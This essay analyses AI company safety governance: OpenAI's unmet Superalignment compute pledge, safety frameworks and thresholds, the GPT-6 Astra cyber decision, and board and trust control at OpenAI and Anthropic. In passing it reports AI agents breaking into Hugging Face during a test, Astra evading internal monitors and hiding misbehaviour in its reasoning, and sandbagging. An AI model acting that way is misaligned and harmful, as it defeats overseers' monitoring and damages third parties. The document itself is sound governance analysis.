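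Computing power, or "compute", is the one resource for which OpenAI made a public promise that outsiders could later check. When it announced Superalignment, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that amount and that the leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the six backed his account. Tech Brew reports that the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

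The promise was hard to check, partly because of how OpenAI worded it:

- It did not specify a timetable. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year or very little until the fourth year.
- It covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the full 20% would amount to just 2% of the new total.
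- It applied to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. The company could therefore have counted work done outside the Superalignment team.

These ambiguities could excuse a low figure in the first year, but not closing the team after ten months without publishing how much compute had gone to the problem or who would use the rest. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In their public reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. That research strategy is defensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

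Superalignment's history also complicates the critics' case for dedicated teams. It was a dedicated team with a famous leader and a public promise, and it still lost the argument over resources. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win more compute, and that he played no part in the team's work after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. One source said the shortages had started earlier. The team apparently had no formal way to make the company keep its promise.

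The fellowship doesn't appear to be a direct replacement for OpenAI's internal safety teams, because OpenAI disbanded the two main ones well over a year before it announced the programme. A fellowship also couldn't do the same work. Superalignment's members were employees who could at least ask for internal chips, while the fellows have API credits and less than five months. The more modest criticism in The Next Web's coverage seems right that OpenAI is funding outside safety research without restoring the teams it closed.

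### The charge of publicity

Some critics go further and argue that safety programmes are mainly publicity, which attracts idealistic recruits and makes strict regulation seem unnecessary while the company continues to build more powerful models at the same speed. A company's motive is hard to establish, and a programme can improve its image while producing good research, as Anthropic's fellowship probably has.

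A fellowship's cost is a better guide than the company's motive, because giving up something valuable for safety is stronger evidence of a company's priorities than spending a trivial amount. OpenAI hasn't announced the size of its cohort, but 20 fellows would cost about $3 million in stipends and computing at the reported maximum. In August 2026 ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $40 billion, or $3 million roughly every 40 minutes. The fellowship may be excellent value, but it costs too little to reveal much about the company's priorities, whereas devoting a fifth of its computing power to safety would have revealed a great deal.

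### Does company money bend research?

Medicine has the best evidence on this question, because researchers have compared thousands of studies by who paid for them. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies in this way. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies generally did not look worse on standard checks of method, so a careful reader of a single sponsored paper might find nothing wrong with it.

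Missing papers are part of the explanation. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials in the files of the American drug regulator with what journals published. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or doubtful. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and only three were published as negative results.

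The evidence on AI is much thinner, and most of it measures how common company funding is. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) draws on public information about computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Among the AI professors whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This shows how many researchers might be open to influence, but finding out whether the money changed their findings would require comparing funded and unfunded studies of the same question.

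The medical results apply only partly to fellowships. A drug manufacturer nearly always wants its trial to succeed, so the direction of any bias is easy to predict. An AI company's interests are more mixed. Anthropic tells the public that advanced AI is dangerous, and a study in which every company's models attempt blackmail supports that message. Anthropic would have more to lose from a study showing that its safeguards fail while a competitor's work. Reviewers should therefore look for a shortage of findings that would hurt the host in particular, more than for general optimism about AI.

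In other respects, fellowships may be more exposed to company influence than drug trials. Company staff suggest the questions, supervise the work and may appear as co-authors, so they can influence the research without anyone tampering with the results. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished drug trials because companies had to register them with the regulator before publication. Fellowships have no equivalent record, so nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for the fellows who haven't published (up to 35% of them).

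Company funding probably affects which questions fellows ask more than the answers they report. This is an inference from medicine and from the fellowships' terms, and comparing company fellows with independently funded ones could prove it wrong. MATS and Astra fellows study similar subjects and could serve as the comparison group, although company staff mentor some of them too.

### Signs of an independent fellowship

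The easiest improvement would be to publish the contract. A 30-day limit on draft reviews, with cuts allowed only for dangerous details or genuine secrets, would be a good sign. So would guaranteed pay until the end of the placement, even if the fellow and mentor fall out.

Outside selection would be stronger evidence of independence, but the company would lose some control. The company could give the money to an independent fund whose panel chose both the fellows and their projects, with company researchers available as advisers. Some projects might then be of little use to the company, which is worth accepting if it wants to call the research independent.

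A public register would account for the missing papers. The company or its partner would list each project when it began and later record whether it led to a paper, a tool or nothing, with a short reason. Listing failed experiments would harm nobody. Readers would notice if most of the projects that disappeared were about the host's own products.

The most convincing sign that a fellowship is independent and can change anything would be a fellow's work leading the company to make a decision against its immediate interests. For example, a fellow might report that a safeguard fails, after which the company delays a release or withdraws a feature and credits the finding, with dates that others can check. Anthropic's rapid-response method comes closest so far, but it helped the company do something it already wanted to do. Fellows who have only public access would most likely find such a flaw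 in a model already on sale. For someone to find it before release, the company would have to give them access to the unreleased model, as embedded assessors can have.

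## Reading a governance plan: thresholds, tests, safeguards and duties

A company's safety framework should include any commitments about what it will do if a fellow or assessor finds a flaw before release. Without such a commitment, they can only guess how the company will respond. Twelve companies published a framework after the Seoul summit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The documents differ, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of them share, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a process for updating the policy. A reader can therefore go through most frameworks in the same order. OpenAI is a useful example because it has two frameworks and one of its models reached the highest threshold in the company's own policy in 2026.

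### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy, first released in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When it announced the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law.

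The Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document of the two, covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

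At the highest risk level, however, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter than its Frontier Governance Framework. Both describe the most dangerous kind of cyber model in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

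Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the document written for regulators makes practical sense. Laws have their own definitions and apply only to certain models, while a company may want to revise its policy as the science changes. Anthropic, for example, keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. But a company can leave its most demanding promise out of the document it wrote for regulators, so anyone quoting a promise should check which document it comes from.

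### What the laws ask for

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) requires a framework that documents how the developer assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risks. The European code of practice calls for a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company assesses and mitigates "systemic" risks and protects its models against theft and attack. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of its European framework.

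OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the obligations that the document addresses: risk assessment, model reporting, security controls, incident response and input from outside experts. The document itself also covers who is responsible for compliance and how OpenAI updates the text. This is OpenAI's account of its own duties, so anyone who suspects a breach should consult the law and the code directly.

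The laws leave the most important choice, how to define the risk levels, to the company. A company can include every required part in its framework and still set the thresholds too high or attach weak safeguards to them.

### Risks and thresholds

The list of risks comes first, since a company has no duties under its framework for a danger it leaves out. OpenAI tracks three areas in its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. To make the list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI also studies five other areas, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, but it sets no thresholds for them.

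OpenAI's first list of risks included persuasion, but the company removed it in 2025 because it did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI partly brought the subject back in 2026 by including "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, probably to satisfy the European code. But it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no levels for it, so no test result triggers a duty.

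The Preparedness Framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for each tracked area. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what they could have done with 2021 tools. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI calls these levels Tier 2 and Tier 3.

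Some thresholds include numbers. OpenAI would consider a model Critical for self-improvement if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a comparable threshold, which is met if the rate of AI progress doubles and AI itself plausibly caused the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective computing power grows ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, a year brings two years' progress, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

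Anthropic (2026) says it added a clearer definition in April 2026, after readers noted that the earlier wording could also refer to doubling researchers' productivity. Outside readers can evidently help improve a threshold, but they can't apply this one because the measurements are inside the company.

### Tests and their timing

OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment, starting with automated evaluations. It sets in advance the score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. It can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because somebody may later find a better way to use it.

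A high score goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The score doesn't trigger anything automatically. That is reasonable, since a test can be faulty, but it means an outsider who knows the score can't work out what the company must do.

OpenAI's testing schedule has also become less definite. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) promised evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. The 2025 version ties testing mainly to deployments, with tests during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify them.

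Tests also become less conclusive as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. A framework should specify what happens in such doubtful cases, which are likely to become common.

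### Safeguards, including for internal use

The Preparedness Framework links each threshold to safeguards:

- At High in biology, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and, before external release, protect it against misuse.
- At High in cybersecurity, it must do the same, and must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale.
- At High in self-improvement, it need only meet the security standard.
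- At Critical in any area, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework's main weakness is that OpenAI gives examples of suitable measures but doesn't say what failure rate would be too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that the safeguards have no stated level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

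Many frameworks are written with public release in mind, but a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

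The Preparedness Framework applies to AI agents used only inside OpenAI if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. The Frontier Governance Framework applies only "in some cases" to internal use, namely when the risk is that a model will evade human oversight. It helps to check whether a plan's rules cover training and testing, and how it defines "deploy", since companies and legislators don't always use the word to mean public release.

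### Reporting and review

OpenAI documents its assessment of each covered model in a model report and publishes details in a system card. Every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It doesn't have to do so if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. Its plan for safety incidents covers how staff investigate them and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

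OpenAI must also assess the Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework has no comparable timetable in its main text. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes how the company uses sandboxing (isolating models from other systems) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. The post does not replace the framework.

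### How Anthropic's plan differs

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. It was the fifth version in less than five months, so a summary written in March could be wrong in places. With any company's plan, it is best to start with the effective date and the list of changes.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
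|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | May 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Purpose | Company policy | Legal duties | Company policy |
| Risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; loss of control | Include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, none for manipulation | Separate thresholds, two of them for weapons |
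| Duty at the highest level | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Company plans for each threshold, with stricter advice for the industry |
| Internal use | Major new agents; all Critical models during development | "In some cases" | Risk reports cover monitoring and sabotage |
| Public reporting | Test results and reasons for major deployments | Model reports and system cards | Risk reports and a safety roadmap |

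The main difference is what Anthropic promises to do alone. For each threshold, its policy lists the company's plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic has given up its earlier promise to keep risks acceptably low whatever its rivals did, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. For example, it recommends that companies whose models could help create new biological weapons should be able to resist even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. People who quote the policy should not present its recommendations as promises.

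Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals and "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress openly. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses a model's overall risk based on its abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards in place, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

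Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have frameworks too, and readers can compare them using the same rows. Companies also borrow from each other. OpenAI says it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria for choosing risks, and that its internal reports resemble Anthropic's.

### From High to Critical: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are the best test so far of whether a framework changes what a company does. A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

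OpenAI's 2023 Critical threshold referred to flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 wording refers to "many" systems. The new wording is more cautious because a model can meet it more easily, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many systems count as "many".

The main events of 2026 were as follows:

- In February, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.
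- In July came the Hugging Face break-in. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI afterwards paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.
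- On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August.
- On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it released it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

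OpenAI then restricted access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, giving them first to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version refuses more requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate work by people trying to fix vulnerabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

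OpenAI also changed its internal rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of all of Astra's tool use, which adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the monitored work. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By the release, it had also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use.

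So the threshold did lead to action, some of it expensive. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The Preparedness Framework says to halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards. From 7 August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It could argue that the halt applied only once it had confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that adequate safeguards were ready by then. A critic could reply that OpenAI has treated other models as over a threshold when it merely couldn't rule that out. The framework doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify who must approve the Critical standard or whether OpenAI must publish it. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was apparently still working on the update when it named Astra.

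The release decision has a similar gap. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a refusal rate of 91.5% leaves about one request in 12 for the other safeguards to catch, and the framework gives no figure to compare that with. The release also depends on monitoring, yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. However, Astra never went after the decoy targets in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, whereas Sol did in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off.

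The Michael Dukakis Institute, which promotes its own registry of AI capabilities, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold, designed the scale, and does the assessment itself. That objection is fair, and it applies to most thresholds in this field.

### Telling a checkable commitment from a vague one

A commitment is checkable if two people who disagree about a company could look at the same public evidence and agree on whether it kept the commitment. The commitment therefore needs to specify who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, and what they will publish.

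Anthropic's first policy, for example, required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that its latest round had been three days late. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic could identify it only because the policy set a specific interval instead of requiring "regular" evaluations. The company then extended the interval to six months.

Certain words remove a duty while leaving the sentence sounding like a promise:

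| Words | Example from OpenAI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "may" | It "may solicit" input from outside experts | It can choose not to |
| "as appropriate" | It will update a model report "as appropriate" | It decides what is appropriate |
| "we aim to" | "We aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes" | A late alert breaks no promise |
| "when available and feasible" | It will work with outside evaluators on these terms | A tight schedule could be an excuse |
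| "sufficiently" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | No result clearly fails |

Words like "may" matter only where they weaken a duty. "May" is harmless in a description of how an attack might happen, but in a sentence about redactions it gives the company a right, and the reader should look for limits on that right.

The clause on outside experts in the Frontier Governance Framework shows how much difference the wording makes. It begins, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". OpenAI could release every future model without consulting anyone and still comply. A checkable version might read:

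> Before releasing any model that reaches Tier 3, OpenAI will give at least two outside assessors four weeks to test its safeguards. Within 30 days of release, it will publish their names, their conclusions and its response to each problem they reported.

The rewritten clause specifies a trigger (Tier 3), how many assessors are needed, a minimum period and a deadline for publication. If OpenAI released a Tier 3 model and no report appeared within 30 days, anyone could see that it had broken the promise. But the clause would still let OpenAI decide whether a model had reached Tier 3, choose the assessors, and release the model whatever they found.

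A checkable promise can still be weak. OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update its model reports, which is a clear deadline, but it can meet that deadline by deciding not to update them.

Companies have a reasonable argument against too much precision. Anthropic says that AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Astra supports that argument, because a framework that had defined Critical by a score on ExploitBench would have relied on a test that OpenAI itself came to distrust. But this is a reason to leave the choice of test open, not to be vague about who must approve the test, when the company must run it or whether it must publish the result.

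## Finding out who can stop a release

Even a precise promise to halt a dangerous model depends on somebody who has the power to order the halt and is willing to use it. Companies rarely describe that power in one place. Some of it is in the safety framework, some in the company's charter (its founding legal document), and some in agreements with regulators or investors, which may be private. An outsider can piece it together by taking one concrete decision, such as whether to release a new model, and asking:

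- Who recommends?
- Who decides?
- Who can overrule the decision?
- Who appoints and removes each of these people?
- What information reaches them, and from whom?
- Has anyone used the power, and what happened next?

It helps to check whether each sentence says who makes the decision. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", without saying who approves it. If no person or committee is named elsewhere in the company's documents, the safest assumption is that management decides.

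Who makes the decision matters more when the rules leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's 2023 framework set fixed limits. The company could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or below, and could continue developing one only if the score was "high" or below. The current framework's "sufficiently minimize" test leaves much more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

### OpenAI's chain of decisions

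OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Anyone in the group who recommends against a release is asking their own boss to give up revenue. Some people will do that, but Altman can reject their advice.

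The next level, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, is more independent. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. The Foundation owns only 26% of this company but controls it. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director. If Altman released a model against the Foundation's wishes, the Foundation could replace the directors, who could then replace him.

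The same memorandum contains a faster remedy. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release is unusually strong because the committee doesn't have to prove that management broke a rule. OpenAI also can't quietly delete this power in the next version of its framework, because the memorandum is an agreement with a state official.

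Although the Foundation and the commercial company are separate institutions, many of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. OpenAI has kept some Foundation directors off the commercial board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer. He has no vote there and can't block anything, but he can report the commercial directors' plans to the Foundation's board, which has the power to block them.

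The committee presumably gets most of its information from the managers it oversees. This is normal for a board committee, but it limits this one, which can halt a release only if it learns about the problem in time. Aprill also complains that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company is governed because it has to disclose so little. OpenAI could address much of this complaint without revealing secrets. For a release like Astra's, it could publish the date the committee received the evidence, whether the committee heard from any outside assessor, and whether the committee asked for changes.

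### Anthropic after its share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. The best source on who controls the company is its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, because a company can be held liable for misleading investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, describes the company's structure as "novel". *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that only one of its five classes of common stock is for sale.

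| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, from a single share | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
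| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which include shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing new shares won't dilute that percentage. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven founders can currently outvote all other shareholders on these matters.

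The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure meant to protect its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors and, according to Anthropic, advises the board and management. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so it would have to work through the directors it elects.

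None of this settles who decides on an ordinary release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but the trust could not veto it under that arrangement.

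To stop a release that Anthropic's managers considered safe, the trustees would first have to find out about the danger. The charter requires Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, but releasing a model to customers may not be one of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees would then have to persuade all four of the directors they elected, since the other three might side with management. Those four could refuse, because directors have their own legal duties and don't have to obey the trustees. The trustees could replace them, but the new directors would need time to study the evidence, and the model might already be on sale.

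The board has a safety and risk committee, which would be a natural place to raise safety concerns. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience deciding when a product is safe enough to sell. But a committee of two directors can't outvote the rest of the board, and an outsider would want to know whether it can delay a release by itself.

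### When the trust had its majority

The trust can have the right to elect a majority of the board before its appointees make up one. An earlier charter, quoted in the online commentary *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, entitled the trust to its final seats eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or in May 2027 at the latest. The commentary cites an estimate that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. But it was only in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, that Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority.

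The gap may have an ordinary explanation, such as a late formal determination by the board, different rules in the charter for counting funds, or the trustees' difficulty in finding a suitable director. But the delay shows why it's worth checking who holds the seats as well as who has the right to fill them.

The majority then lasted about a month. A trust-elected director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty when loops described the board in October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months Dario Amodei could have had the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answers "Kinda" when he asks whether the trust really elects a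 majority.

### Who chooses the trustees, and who can change the trust

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so shareholders can't vote out a trustee who costs them money. But Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees who choose their own successors may keep choosing people like themselves. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

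It is harder to establish how somebody could weaken or abolish the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend it, including one that lets a large enough majority of stockholders make changes without the trustees' consent. That route was a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Before the listing, loops found no such override in the company's charter, which let the trust's special shares be converted into ordinary ones only if the trust agreed, and concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also private at the time, might have restricted whom the trust could elect.

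The 2026 prospectus adds to the founders' power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He reports that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. On this reading, the trust can resist outside investors more easily than it can resist founders and employees acting together. Anthropic may have intended this, since it designed the structure to keep commercial pressure away from the mission. But founders and employees can also want a release that the trustees think is dangerous.

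Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will lose its special power and the Class E shares will expire. The trust would then have the most power in the company. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, which would make it slower to take over through elections. thezvi expects these changes to come well after the years that Anthropic itself considers most dangerous, when the trust's original purpose would matter less.

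### The case for and against Anthropic's structure

In the prospectus, Anthropic defends the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds in their favour that a majority vote among seven people spreads power more widely than control by one, and that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The company also warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning would find it harder to complain if Anthropic postponed a launch.

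But the warning permits the directors to put safety first and doesn't require it. By law, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its public purpose. A board could release a risky model and argue that it had balanced all three. The founders also have a lot to gain from a successful product. Each holds between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, including some options. Even a fifth of that stake would be a fortune at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the listing.

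thezvi objects that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The directors it has chosen support him to some extent. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and neither Narasimhan nor Liddell made his name in AI. They may be excellent directors, and a board needs people who can run a large company. But if the three of them had to judge whether Anthropic's tests had missed something, they would depend heavily on its staff or on outside assessors.

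Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the one that requires an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. This gives an executive a role that other listed companies usually keep for independent directors, but it doesn't give management control of the board, because the trust still elects most of the directors.

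The strongest practical criticism is about secrecy. loops argued that a company with a public purpose should publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, and thought the listing might force it to. Anyone checking now can look for both among the exhibits to the final prospectus, starting with the clauses on amendment.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have internal safety bodies but nothing comparable to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assigned approval of its response plans to internal groups such as its AGI Safety Council. These groups can include experts and may well stop a release, but they answer to Google's management, and Google's founders hold most of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Meta's framework leaves the decision on a dangerous model to senior managers,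 who work for Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive and controlling shareholder.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's own share listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. If Musk wanted to release a model and his safety staff objected, they could try to persuade him, resign or go to the authorities. There is no sign of a body inside the company that could overrule him.

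Control by one person can help or hurt safety. A controlling shareholder who worries about a model can quickly stop its release, and investors can't fire him for it, but nobody can force him to stop a release either. Meta shareholders tried for years to raise issues such as children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. They could put a proposal to a vote, but they couldn't win without Zuckerberg's support. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

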